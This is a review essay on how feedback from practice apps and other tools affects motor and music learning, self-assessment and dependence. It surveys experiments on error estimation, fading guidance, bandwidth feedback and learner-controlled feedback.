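*Examining the impact of error estimation on the effects of self-controlled feedback* (Barros, Yantha and colleagues, 2019) tested whether estimating errors helps people learn. In the first experiment, 60 blindfolded adults threw a beanbag with their weaker hand at a target on the floor three metres away. They were told where it had landed on three of every ten throws. Twenty of them chose which throws to hear about, and their choices set the schedule for the other 40. Of those 40, half also had to estimate their score out of 100 and the direction of their miss after every throw, and half gave no estimates.

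The next day, all three groups threw without feedback from three metres and then from four. The group that had estimated scored significantly more points than either of the others. The average error in its estimates had also fallen during practice, from about 27 points to 17.

This fits the idea that beginners can train their own judgement against an outside standard, even when they get true feedback on fewer than a third of their throws. But everyone who gave estimates also got some feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the standard from the effect of practising judgement. The estimates may also have improved because people's scores became steadier, which would have made guessing their usual score more accurate.

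In the second experiment, sixty other people learned to move a lever back and forth in a set pattern that should take 900 milliseconds. All of them saw their time on 20 of 60 attempts, but one group had to guess it first. The next day, everyone estimated their times in tests without feedback. The average size of a person's bias in estimating was 89 milliseconds in the group that had practiced guessing and 167 milliseconds in the group that had not.

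These two groups received the same amount of true feedback but judged themselves differently. If the difference is real, a display's effect on self-assessment depends partly on what learners do before they see it. The evidence that guessing improved the movement itself was weaker this time, because the groups did not differ significantly (p = .073).

Barros and colleagues also found that people who estimated their times well tended to move accurately, with a correlation of 0.83 on the retention test. Some of this correlation may come from the way the errors are calculated. If people had no idea how long their movements took and all guessed the goal time of 900 milliseconds, someone who took 1,000 milliseconds would be off by 100 in both the movement and the estimate, and someone who took 950 would be off by 50 in both. The two errors would correlate perfectly even though nobody had judged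 their own timing. The same effect could explain part of the gap between 89 and 167.

A 2017 experiment by Michael Carter and Diane Ste-Marie, which Barros and colleagues describe, avoids this problem because it interfered with self-assessment instead of measuring it. Learners chose when to receive feedback, but some had to do another task between the movement and the feedback. Those people learned less than the ones who had no extra task.

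Still, the benefit of explicit guessing is not well established. Schmidt and Shapiro found it in only two of four experiments, and Barros and colleagues found it clearly in one of two.

### Feeling that one has learned

The violinist also has to judge how much of today's improvement she will keep, so that she can decide whether a piece is ready or needs another week. A practice app can distort this judgement even when all its feedback is correct.

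In *Judgments of learning are significantly higher ...* (Carter, Smith and Ste-Marie, 2016), 40 adults tossed small balls at a target they could not see. After every six tosses, half learned the results of their three best tosses and the other half the results of their three worst. Everyone then predicted how accurate they would be the next day without feedback.

People who saw their best tosses expected to do better than people who saw their worst, and they still expected this the next day, just before the test. But the two groups were about equally accurate in practice and on the test. The more optimistic group showed no sign of having learned more, though with 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in learning.

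All the feedback was true. The experimenters had told half of the people in each group which tosses they would be shown, but telling them made no significant difference to their predictions. They could have reasoned that the three hidden tosses were worse, or better, than the ones they saw, but evidently they did not allow for this enough. An app that replays a learner's best take or highlights her highest score could raise her expectations in the same way.

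Experienced musicians also misjudge what they will retain. Carter and colleagues describe an experiment in which pianists with more than ten years of training on average practised melodies in a fixed or a mixed order. The pianists believed the fixed order would help them more, but they remembered the melodies better after the mixed order. In related experiments with key-pressing sequences, fixed-order practice produced better scores during the session, and people seem to have judged how much they had learned by those scores. Anna, in the invented example at the start, would make the same mistake if she expected her practice score of 90 to predict how she would play without her app.

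Such misjudgements matter most when learners decide how long to practise. In another experiment that Carter and colleagues describe, people learning to throw darts could stop whenever they liked, and some stopped after as few as 20 throws. The group as a whole had not significantly improved, yet one of the two main reasons people gave for stopping was that they were satisfied with their level.

### How well musicians judge their own playing

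Comparing a student's rating of her own performance with an expert's seems the obvious test, but experts' ratings are themselves unreliable. In the study of bel canto singing mentioned earlier, a single expert's rating had a reliability of 0.40. In standard test theory, the highest correlation that even a perfect judge could expect with such a rating is the square root of its reliability:

√0.40 ≈ 0.63

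The average of four experts' marks had a reliability of 0.73, which raises the limit on how strongly a student's self-ratings can correlate with that average to about 0.85. The limit is lower for a single teacher's marks, so a student whose ratings of her own singing correlate with them at 0.5 may be judging quite well.

Measuring pitch avoids this problem, but the results are discouraging. Schlegel and Springer tested trombonists at high school level or above and found that their confidence had little to do with how well in tune they played. Beginners presumably do no better, though the experiment did not include any.

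Self-assessment is hard partly because a player has to listen and play at the same time. A recording lets her listen afterwards. *Intelligent scaffolding for musical practice* (Li, Galera-Núñez and Zhang, 2026), a review of technology for independent practice, describes a randomised trial with 16 university guitarists. Half of them watched videos of their own playing, recorded four times over ten practice sessions. This changed how they commented on their playing, especially among the more advanced players. Their comments did not necessarily become more accurate, and groups of eight are too small to show much about who benefits most.

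There is similarly little evidence in music for more general training in self-evaluation. *From Practice to Reflection* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found 31 studies of teaching meant to improve metacognition (awareness and control of one's own thinking) or self-regulated learning (the cycle of planning, monitoring and reviewing one's own work). Only seven were suitable for a combined statistical analysis. Metacognition and self-regulated learning are also both much broader than self-assessment, and a learner can plan carefully and keep a thoughtful diary while consistently mishearing her own pitch.

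### Trainee teachers who compared recordings

*AI-assisted feedback and reflection in vocal music training* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) studied trainee teachers in China who were learning to sing. For six weeks, all the trainees had a weekly group lesson and practised four times a week. A randomly chosen half also used a web page where they could record themselves and play the recording alongside their teacher's demonstration. The page showed both as sound waves but did not mark anything right or wrong. These trainees also wrote weekly journals, received teachers' comments on their recordings and asked a chatbot questions.

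The web page, for example, supplies a standard and leaves the judging to the learner. Several trainees wrote that they had noticed mistakes only after recording themselves. One wrote that it is easy to assume you are singing correctly when you have nothing to compare with. The chatbot instead gave advice on problems that trainees described to it, so somebody had to notice the problem first. That person was not always the trainee. One trainee asked about breath control because a teacher kept raising it.

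Two singing teachers who had not taught the trainees rated recordings of the same piece made before and after the six weeks. The trainees answered a questionnaire about their own metacognition on a five-point scale.

| Average score | Extra tools, before | Extra tools, after | Lessons only, before | Lessons only, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | 3.44 | 3.69 | 3.52 | 3.46 |
| Singing | 3.25 | 3.62 | 3.07 | 3.31 |

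The change in metacognition differed significantly between the groups (p = .03). Both groups sang better by the end, but their improvements did not differ significantly (p = .13). Final metacognition scores did not predict final singing scores after adjustment for starting scores (p = .82). According to Zhang's review of vocal feedback, this is the only formal test of whether such monitoring makes singers more skilled.

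A trainee who scored one point higher on metacognition would sing an estimated 0.02 points better, with a margin of error of about 0.2 either way. The tools had raised metacognition by about 0.3 points relative to lessons alone. Even at the top of that range, this would improve singing by only about 0.07 points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. If the extra tools helped these trainees sing, it was probably not by raising their questionnaire scores.

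The rise in metacognition is also open to doubt. The group with the extra tools had attended an hour's session on metacognitive theory, so its members knew what kind of answers showed progress. Li and colleagues recruited 100 trainees, 50 for each group, but analysed only 80, leaving out some people, including those who had not completed the practice tasks, recordings or journals. Only one group had to keep journals, and it lost 12 members while the other lost 8, so the trainees who remained in it may have been the more reflective ones.

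The study cannot show whether the trainees learned to judge their own singing more accurately, because it compared their general statements about themselves with experts' ratings of one song. Having the trainees rate their own recordings on the qualities the experts rated, such as pitch and breath management, could have tested this.

### Four months with a violin app

*Exploring the impact of AI-assisted practice applications on music learners' performance* compared 40 violin students at a Chinese conservatory over four months. Twenty used the app Violy for one or two of their three to five hours of daily practice, and the other 20 practised without it. None were beginners; all had played for more than ten years. The study was not randomised, but the groups had similar scores at the start.

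| Average score | App, before | App, after | No app, before | No app, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in learning music (1 to 7) | 5.20 | 5.87 | 5.45 | 4.43 |
| Confidence in performing (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 5.79 | 4.72 | 3.92 |
| Violin exam mark | 85.3 | 86.9 | 84.7 | 83.8 |

The two groups' changes differed significantly on all three measures. The examiners did not know who had used the app, so their marks are a fairly independent check. The marks suggest that the app users' extra confidence had some basis. Any dependence on the app was not enough to put them behind the other group in the exam.

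The students knew who had the app, and part of the gap in confidence may come from the excitement of trying something new. Much of the gap comes from a steep fall in confidence in the group without the app, which the researchers attribute to harder pieces in the new semester.

Higher confidence alongside higher marks still does not mean better self-assessment. Suppose that each student had predicted her exam mark, and take two invented outcomes:

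| | Predicted mark | Actual mark |
|---|---|---|
| First outcome, with app | 87 | 87 |
| First outcome, without app | 78 | 84 |
| Second outcome, with app | 95 | 87 |
| Second outcome, without app | 84 | 84 |

The app users are more confident and play better in both cases. They judge their own playing more accurately than non-users in the first case and less accurately in the second. The conservatory study's results fit either case because its seven-point confidence scores and exam marks have no common unit.

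In interviews with ten of the app users, one said that a student practising alone might not hear a mistake or might play past it, whereas the app identified every wrong note. Another said, "I use the scores to assess my level." The researchers count this as self-reflection supported by the app, but the student could equally have stopped assessing her own level because the app does it for her. To find out, researchers would have to hide the score and ask her to estimate it.

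A newer, much larger study leaves this ambiguity unresolved. *Deliberate practice in the age of artificial intelligence* (Song, 2026) followed 512 conservatory musicians through a 16-week semester. Those who used AI practice apps more tended to regulate their own learning better later on, and those who regulated it better tended to receive higher instructor ratings afterwards. The study did not assign app use, so keen students may have used the apps more and also practised more thoughtfully for other reasons. Regulating practice well can also include relying on an app's feedback to decide what to practise next.

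### Who does the judging

*Intelligent scaffolding for musical practice* reviews 16 studies, including those of the trainee teachers and the conservatory violinists. It concludes that recording tools mainly support planning and reflection, while programs that mark errors support monitoring during practice. It names two risks that it considers insufficiently studied: too much support may weaken learners' independence, and looking at a screen may draw attention away from the sound.

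The 16 studies in the review mostly measured other outcomes, such as motivation, confidence or satisfaction. The summary table lists the quality or ability of self-assessment as an outcome in only two of them. One is the trial with the guitarists, and the other is an evaluation of piano software that did not clearly report how many learners took part and received the lowest quality ratings in the review.

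*Empowerment or dependency* (2026), a review of 21 studies that overlap with these, looks more closely at how learners rely on a program's judgement instead of their own. In one study of piano teaching with AI feedback, students became more confident but no more inclined to credit success to their own efforts. The review warns that their confidence may depend on the tool and could disappear without it. That is possible, but if the tool was why they played better, crediting it was accurate self-assessment. Only a test without the tool could show whether their confidence was justified.

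Score chasing is a more worrying sign. The review describes a Spanish study in which violin and viola beginners, aged 10 or 11, used software that rated their intonation. The children used it to plan their practice and adjust their pitch, but some also kept repeating an exercise to get a perfect 10, in one case 32 times, while ignoring the corrections on the screen.

A child can get a 10 this way without improving at all. Suppose that she has a one in ten chance of a perfect score on any attempt and learns nothing from one attempt to the next. Her chance of getting at least one 10 in 32 attempts is

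1 − 0.9³² ≈ 0.97

If she then stops and takes the 10 as her level, she badly misjudges her playing, even though the software scored every attempt correctly. The Spanish study shows that beginners can use a score like this, but with only four participants it can't show how many do.

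## Whether tools can be designed to avoid dependence

Instead of colouring every note as it sounds, a practice app can be designed to show less feedback as the learner improves, leave small errors unmarked, or prompt the learner to judge her own playing first. Most of these changes are meant to reduce dependence, but few help a learner notice when a correction is wrong, and some could make that harder.

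### Withdrawing help on a schedule

The simplest remedy is to start with plenty of help and remove it in steps. Beginners then get feedback while they can't yet find their own errors, and later have to practise finding them. The reviews of feedback frequency suggest that giving feedback after fewer attempts makes little difference on average. Removing help gradually may matter more when the help comes during the movement, where dependence seems to be strongest.

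Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Scaffolding to Internalization*, tested fading on people learning chest compressions for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which should be 5 to 6 centimetres deep at a rate of 100 to 120 a minute. One instructor told the researchers that novices keep a standard rhythm while a metronome is on but quickly drift without it. Another said that novices' compressions gradually return to a comfortable depth. Schmidt's students drifted in much the same way without their graph.

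The researchers built a training dummy whose chest could change its resistance and push back in rhythm. A headset drew a ring on the chest that changed colour with the depth of the compressions. Twelve novices had all this help through three rounds of practice. Another twelve had full help only in the first round. In the second round, their help was weaker and the ring appeared only when they went clearly wrong. In the third, they got little more than a flashing word and a single push. Everyone then took tests without help.

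| Success rate without help | Constant help in practice | Fading help in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, straight after practice | 81.8% | 78.5% |
| Depth, 30 days later | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| Rate, straight after practice | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| Rate, 30 days later | 77.9% | 79.7% |

The group with fading help was behind at first and ahead a month later, as the guidance hypothesis predicts. The later differences were statistically significant but smaller than two percentage points. Three other groups of twelve practised with simpler help that stayed constant, and their success rates for depth after 30 days were between 50 and 63 per cent. The quality of the help seems to have mattered more than its gradual removal.

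Everyone in the fading group moved to the next stage after each round, however well they were doing, so a slow learner could lose the help before getting much from it.

*Sensor-based augmented visual feedback for coordination training in healthy adults* describes a much larger trial, which used fading feedback to teach 320 runners to land more softly over eight treadmill sessions in two weeks. Afterwards, they hit the ground with less force than a control group, and they later had fewer injuries. But the control group had no feedback and no instruction to run softly, so the trial shows that the training worked but not whether fading the feedback helped.

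Other tests of guidance end too early to show whether people come to depend on it. In *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (2026), people assembling parts by hand moved better with full guidance than with partial guidance or none, but nobody tested them later without guidance.

### A guide that fades as the learner improves

*Skill-Adaptive Ghost Instructors* (Hsieh, Visser and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives learners less help as they play better. The learner wears a virtual-reality headset and sees a keyboard, her own hand in blue, and a grey "ghost" hand that plays the melody with the correct fingers. The ghost fades when she plays well and returns when she makes mistakes.

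The program gives her three marks between 0 and 1. She gets 1 for pitch if she presses the right key within 120 milliseconds of the right moment, and otherwise 0. Her timing mark is 1 if she is exactly on time and falls steadily to 0 at 120 milliseconds early or late. She gets 1 for the right finger, 0.5 for a finger next to it and 0 for any other. The program then calculates how visible the ghost should be:

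score = 0.7 × pitch + 0.2 × timing + 0.1 × fingering

error = 1 − score

opacity = 0.08 + 0.72 × smoothed error

An opacity of 0 would make the hand invisible and 1 would make it solid. If the learner keeps playing in the same way, the hand settles at these values:

| How she plays | Error | Opacity |
|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 0 | 0.08 |
| Right key and time, neighbouring finger | 0.05 | 0.12 |
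| Right key and time, finger further away | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Right key and finger, 60 milliseconds late | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Right time and finger, wrong key | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Right key and finger, over 120 milliseconds late | 0.90 | 0.73 |

In the third row her pitch and timing are perfect, so her score is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 and her error is 0.1. The guide's opacity is 0.08 + 0.72 × 0.1, or about 0.15. The guide almost vanishes even though her fingering is wrong and its main purpose is to show the fingers. If she takes the faint hand as a sign that she is playing correctly, she makes an omission error, like the dancer who hears no clapping.

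The weights cause this problem. Hsieh and colleagues chose them because beginners' courses tend to put the right notes first, and they accept that other weights may suit other learners. A program that used the worst of the three marks instead of a weighted sum would show the hand at its maximum opacity of 0.8 until she changed fingers.

The program also smooths the error that determines what the learner sees. At each update, the smoothed error moves only part of the way towards the new error, and it moves faster when her playing improves than when it gets worse. For example, if it closed 30 per cent of the gap when the error fell and 10 per cent when it rose, then five updates after a jump from 0.1 to 0.7 it would have reached only 0.35, but five updates after a fall from 0.7 to 0.1 it would be down to 0.20. The real system delays changes by roughly half a second to a second, which gives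 the learner a chance to correct herself before the hand shows her the answer.

Thirty adults each learned two 12-second melodies with the right hand, one with the adaptive ghost and one with a ghost at a fixed opacity of 0.5. The researchers varied the order and which melody went with which ghost. The players practiced for about ten minutes and then took a test without the ghost. They then worked on a hard Sudoku, to keep them from rehearsing, and took another test about ten minutes after the first.

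| Accuracy without the ghost | Fixed, at once | Fixed, ten minutes later | Adaptive, at once | Adaptive, ten minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 96.8% | 87.8% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Fingering | 88.2% | 76.7% | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| Timing | 55.0% | 55.0% | 54.4% | 46.8% |

Across the two tests, pitch and fingering were significantly better after practice with the adaptive ghost, but timing did not differ significantly. The low weight on fingering evidently did little harm in this short task. Perhaps players copied the ghost's fingering early on, when their wrong notes kept the hand visible.

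Octave errors may explain much of the gap in pitch. Several people played consistently an octave too high on the later test of the melody they had learned with the fixed ghost, and Hsieh and colleagues identify three of them. If three people in 30 scored zero for pitch, the average would drop by about ten points, roughly the whole fall from 96.8 to 87.8 per cent. Those players would have remembered the tune but put their hand in the wrong place. Octave errors do not obviously explain the fall in fingering, so the fingering result is better evidence for the adaptive ghost.

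A ten-minute delay is also too short to show what a learner will remember the next day. Half of the players had piano experience, though they gained about as much from the adaptive ghost as the others did. Nobody practised without a ghost, so the experiment cannot show whether either version was better than having no ghost.

The study also cannot separate the effect of fading from that of the built-in delay, because only the adaptive ghost had the delay. The fading may have been modest. Players began their second melody with average scores of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, and many never passed 0.6. At a score of 0.6, the adaptive ghost has an opacity of about 0.37, which is not much fainter than the fixed one. A fairer test would include a ghost that was always faint and another that faded on a schedule.

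### Staying silent about small errors

Some rowing simulators draw the oar's path only when the rower's error passes a set limit. This method, called bandwidth feedback, should prevent needless corrections.

Bandwidth feedback also fades by itself as the learner improves. Suppose the violinist's errors follow a bell curve centred on the right pitch, and her app stays silent when she is within 20 cents of it. The app corrects about 62 notes in 100 when her errors have a standard deviation of 40 cents, and about 5 in 100 once she has reduced it to 10 cents. An app that turns good notes green also has a tolerance, but it still gives her feedback on every note.

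*Benefits of Bandwidth Feedback in Learning a Complex Gymnastic Skill* describes a trial of a version of this in ordinary training. Thirty boys aged about 11, with one or two years of competition experience, practised a round-off and back somersault 640 times over 16 weeks. Half were told about every error, and the other half only about errors in a few key positions, such as take-off and landing, that experienced coaches had chosen. The second group received about 5.5 corrections a session, compared with 7.9 for the first. Judges scored the second group 6 points out of 100 higher the day after training ended and 7 points higher a week later.

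People, not a machine, gave these corrections, and they were limited by the kind of error rather than its size. The boys may have gained as much from hearing about the most important errors as from hearing fewer corrections.

Both groups also had to assume that silence meant they had performed correctly. That assumption is reasonable when a good coach is watching, but it leads a learner using an app to treat every error the software misses as correct. A designer could reduce this danger by having the app mark the notes it could not judge, so that silence would mean only that it had detected no error.

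### Asking the learner first

An app could wait to show its colour-coded pitch feedback until the violinist has tapped "sharp", "flat" or "in tune". It therefore couldn't show the feedback live as the violinist plays. Having learners guess before they see feedback gave promising but mixed results in experiments by Barros and colleagues.

Guessing might also protect her from wrong corrections, which fading cannot do. If she has judged a note to be in tune and then sees red, she notices the conflict and has a reason to play the open string. If she never made a judgement, she may not notice any conflict. But the people who guessed in those experiments always received true feedback, so the results do not show whether guessing helps anyone resist false feedback, and she might conclude that her ear was wrong again.

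A warning alone did little to help Buekers and Magill's learners, who also seemed to need practice in judging their performance without the tool. Guessing how they did before seeing the tool's feedback would give learners that practice. A useful experiment would give learners both the warning and the guessing practice, then make some of the tool's corrections false and count how many of the false ones they followed.

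*Profy*, which describes a program that highlights passages of piano playing for review, proposes something similar. It suggests that pianists treat a highlight as a place to listen again, because the highlight may reflect expressive playing or a sensor fault. To discourage pianists from following highlights passively, it proposes separate "Explore" and "Verify" modes. Pianists would have to listen, and perhaps briefly explain the problem, before choosing a passage to practise. The developers have not tested whether this routine helps anyone learn.

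### Letting the learner choose

Another idea is to let learners decide when they get feedback. Some supporters think having a choice motivates people, while others think people ask for feedback when they are unsure and so learn more from it. For about 25 years, most researchers considered the benefit well established.

In *Meta-Analytic Findings of the Self-Controlled Motor Learning Literature*, McKay, Yantha and colleagues (2022) pooled 52 results from 2,061 people to compare learners who could choose some aspect of their practice with learners who could not. Those with a choice did moderately better on retention tests (g = 0.44), but only in published studies. When the researchers corrected for selective reporting of significant results, the estimate fell to g = 0.107. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen learner who had a choice would beat one who had none about 53 per cent of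 the time. McKay and colleagues conclude that the benefit is small and "not currently distinguishable from zero".

St. Germain, McKay and colleagues (2022), in *Exercising choice over feedback schedules during practice is not advantageous*, tested the effect of choosing when to get feedback in two experiments with 228 people. People swung a handle out and back with an arm they could not see, trying to reverse direction at 40 degrees after 225 milliseconds. They made 72 practice attempts and got feedback on 24. Half chose which 24. Each of the others was paired with a chooser and got feedback on the same attempts, without knowing why.

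The next day, without feedback, the people who had chosen were no more accurate than the others and no better at estimating their errors. They had not felt more motivated either. The combined estimate for retention was g = 0.05 in favour of choosing, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.23.

The content of the feedback mattered more. People who saw the exact size of their error improved, and so did people who saw only its direction, such as "too far" or "too slow". The 76 people who saw only "hit" or "miss" did not improve. Only a perfect attempt counted as a hit, so they saw almost nothing but misses. A practice app with a reasonable tolerance is more encouraging. But if it marks a wrong note in red without an arrow, a violinist who cannot hear whether she is sharp or flat still doesn't know which way to correct it.

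Letting learners choose whether feedback comes during or after an attempt may work better than letting them choose which attempts get feedback. In *Effects of self-control of feedback timing on motor learning* (2025), people squeezed a cylinder to match a target force that changed every ten seconds. The first experiment split 42 people into three groups. One always saw its force during the attempt, another always saw it afterwards, and the third chose between the two before each of its 12 practice attempts. All three groups took a test without feedback a week later.

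| Feedback in practice | Average error a week later, in grams |
|---|---|
| Always live | 11.0 |
| Always afterwards | 6.7 |
| Learner's choice | 5.2 |

The group with the live display was the most accurate during practice but the least accurate a week later, a clear case of dependence. Learners who could choose used the live display on 61 per cent of attempts in the first third of practice and 29 per cent in the last third, though nobody had advised them to use it less.

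A second experiment tested whether choosing had helped the learners or only the mixture of live and later feedback. It gave 17 people a choice and imposed their choices on 17 others. A week later, the choosers' average error was 4.9 grams, compared with 8.6 grams for the others. An app that copied the pattern, switching from live to later feedback, might therefore help less than one that let learners decide.

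But that gap is about 1.3 standard deviations, roughly twelve times the corrected average from McKay and colleagues. Because the groups were so small, a result this large needs repeating, preferably with more than 12 practice attempts and a more complex skill.

The review of sensor-based feedback describes a golf study in which 44 novices practised chip shots. Those who could ask to see video of their technique did so on only 9 per cent of attempts on average. They did no better on a retention test than people who got the video on a matched schedule, but did better on a transfer test.

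Letting learners choose when to get feedback does little to protect them from wrong corrections. A learner who asks the app for feedback when she is unsure gets it when she is least able to dispute it.

### Making errors larger

A machine can also push learners further off course, so that they get more practice at noticing and correcting errors. Williams, Tremblay and Carnahan (2016), in *It Pays to Go Off-Track*, had 27 adults trace a wavy line 100 times with a pen-like device. When people strayed from the line, the device pulled nine of them back towards it, pushed another nine further away, and did nothing for the rest.

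During practice, the people the device pushed away from the correct movement made more than twice as much error as the others. The next day, with the forces off, they were more accurate than the people it had pulled back toward the correct movement. The group that had practised without any force scored in between and did not differ significantly from either. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against correcting the movement for learners than for increasing their errors.

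People with the helpful pull had also finished each tracing in about 10 seconds, compared with 16 for the group without forces. Williams and colleagues suggest that people with the pull may have rushed because they knew the device would keep them on the line. The headphones that played young violinists a corrected version of their own notes gave similar help by hiding errors the pupils needed to hear.

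A practice app could enlarge errors on the screen instead. Suppose it multiplies the violinist's true error, e, by k, and she corrects by a fraction c of what she reads. Her next error is

e − c × k × e = (1 − ck) × e

Suppose an app doubles the errors it shows, so a beginner who is 20 cents sharp sees an error of 40. She reaches the right pitch if she corrects by half of what she sees, but if she corrects by the full amount, she goes 20 cents flat, then 20 cents sharp again. A note that is in tune still reads zero, so enlarged errors would not lead her towards a wrong pitch the way a tool with a constant error does.

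Enlarging errors might discourage a beginner. Williams and colleagues mention a golf putting experiment in which it reduced motivation and made no difference to later performance.

### A teacher who interprets the data

A teacher can look at an app's record of a week's practice and decide which errors matter, what caused them and which corrections were false. In one of the surgical trials, students scored best on the final task when a teacher rephrased the AI tutor's findings, but the trial did not test whether the teacher would catch the tutor's mistakes.

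Learners seem to want this kind of help. In *CANINE* (2026), a study of coaching for people who use a robot guide dog, seven of ten participants preferred a human expert to an automated coach. They valued physical correction and having their questions answered. Two preferred the automated coach for its consistency and privacy. These preferences do not show which coach taught them better.

A teacher is also a safeguard only if she suspects the tool, as the violin lesson with the wrong G sharps showed. Many adult amateurs have no teacher to ask.

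### Which problem each remedy addresses

| Remedy | Effect on dependence | Effect on following wrong corrections | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading on a schedule | Small benefit after 30 days | None expected | CPR training in a laboratory |
| Fading with performance | Promising after ten minutes | Could hide errors | Virtual piano in a laboratory |
| Silence within an error band | Benefit after a week | Fewer corrections, but silence can mislead | Gymnastics training, with human feedback |
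| Guessing first | Plausible, with mixed results | Plausible but untested in these experiments | Laboratory throwing and timing tasks |
| Learner's choice | Little or none, except perhaps for timing | None expected | Laboratory arm and grip tasks |
| Larger errors | Better than physical help, not clearly better than none | None expected | Laboratory tracing task |
| Teacher's interpretation | Unclear | Useful if the teacher spots the fault | Surgical simulator |

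Only the gymnastics trial ran for months in ordinary training, and it did not involve a machine. The virtual piano is the closest match to an app that teaches an instrument, but its players had no physical keys to press and practised each melody for only ten minutes.

The remedies can also work against each other. Fading and error bands reduce dependence by giving the learner less feedback, so she has to interpret its absence more often. If she has learned that no colour means a good note, she will be slow to notice when the microphone has missed a bad one. The app could occasionally ask her to judge a phrase it has left unmarked, then play her recording alongside a correct version. This would let her check both her own ear and the app.
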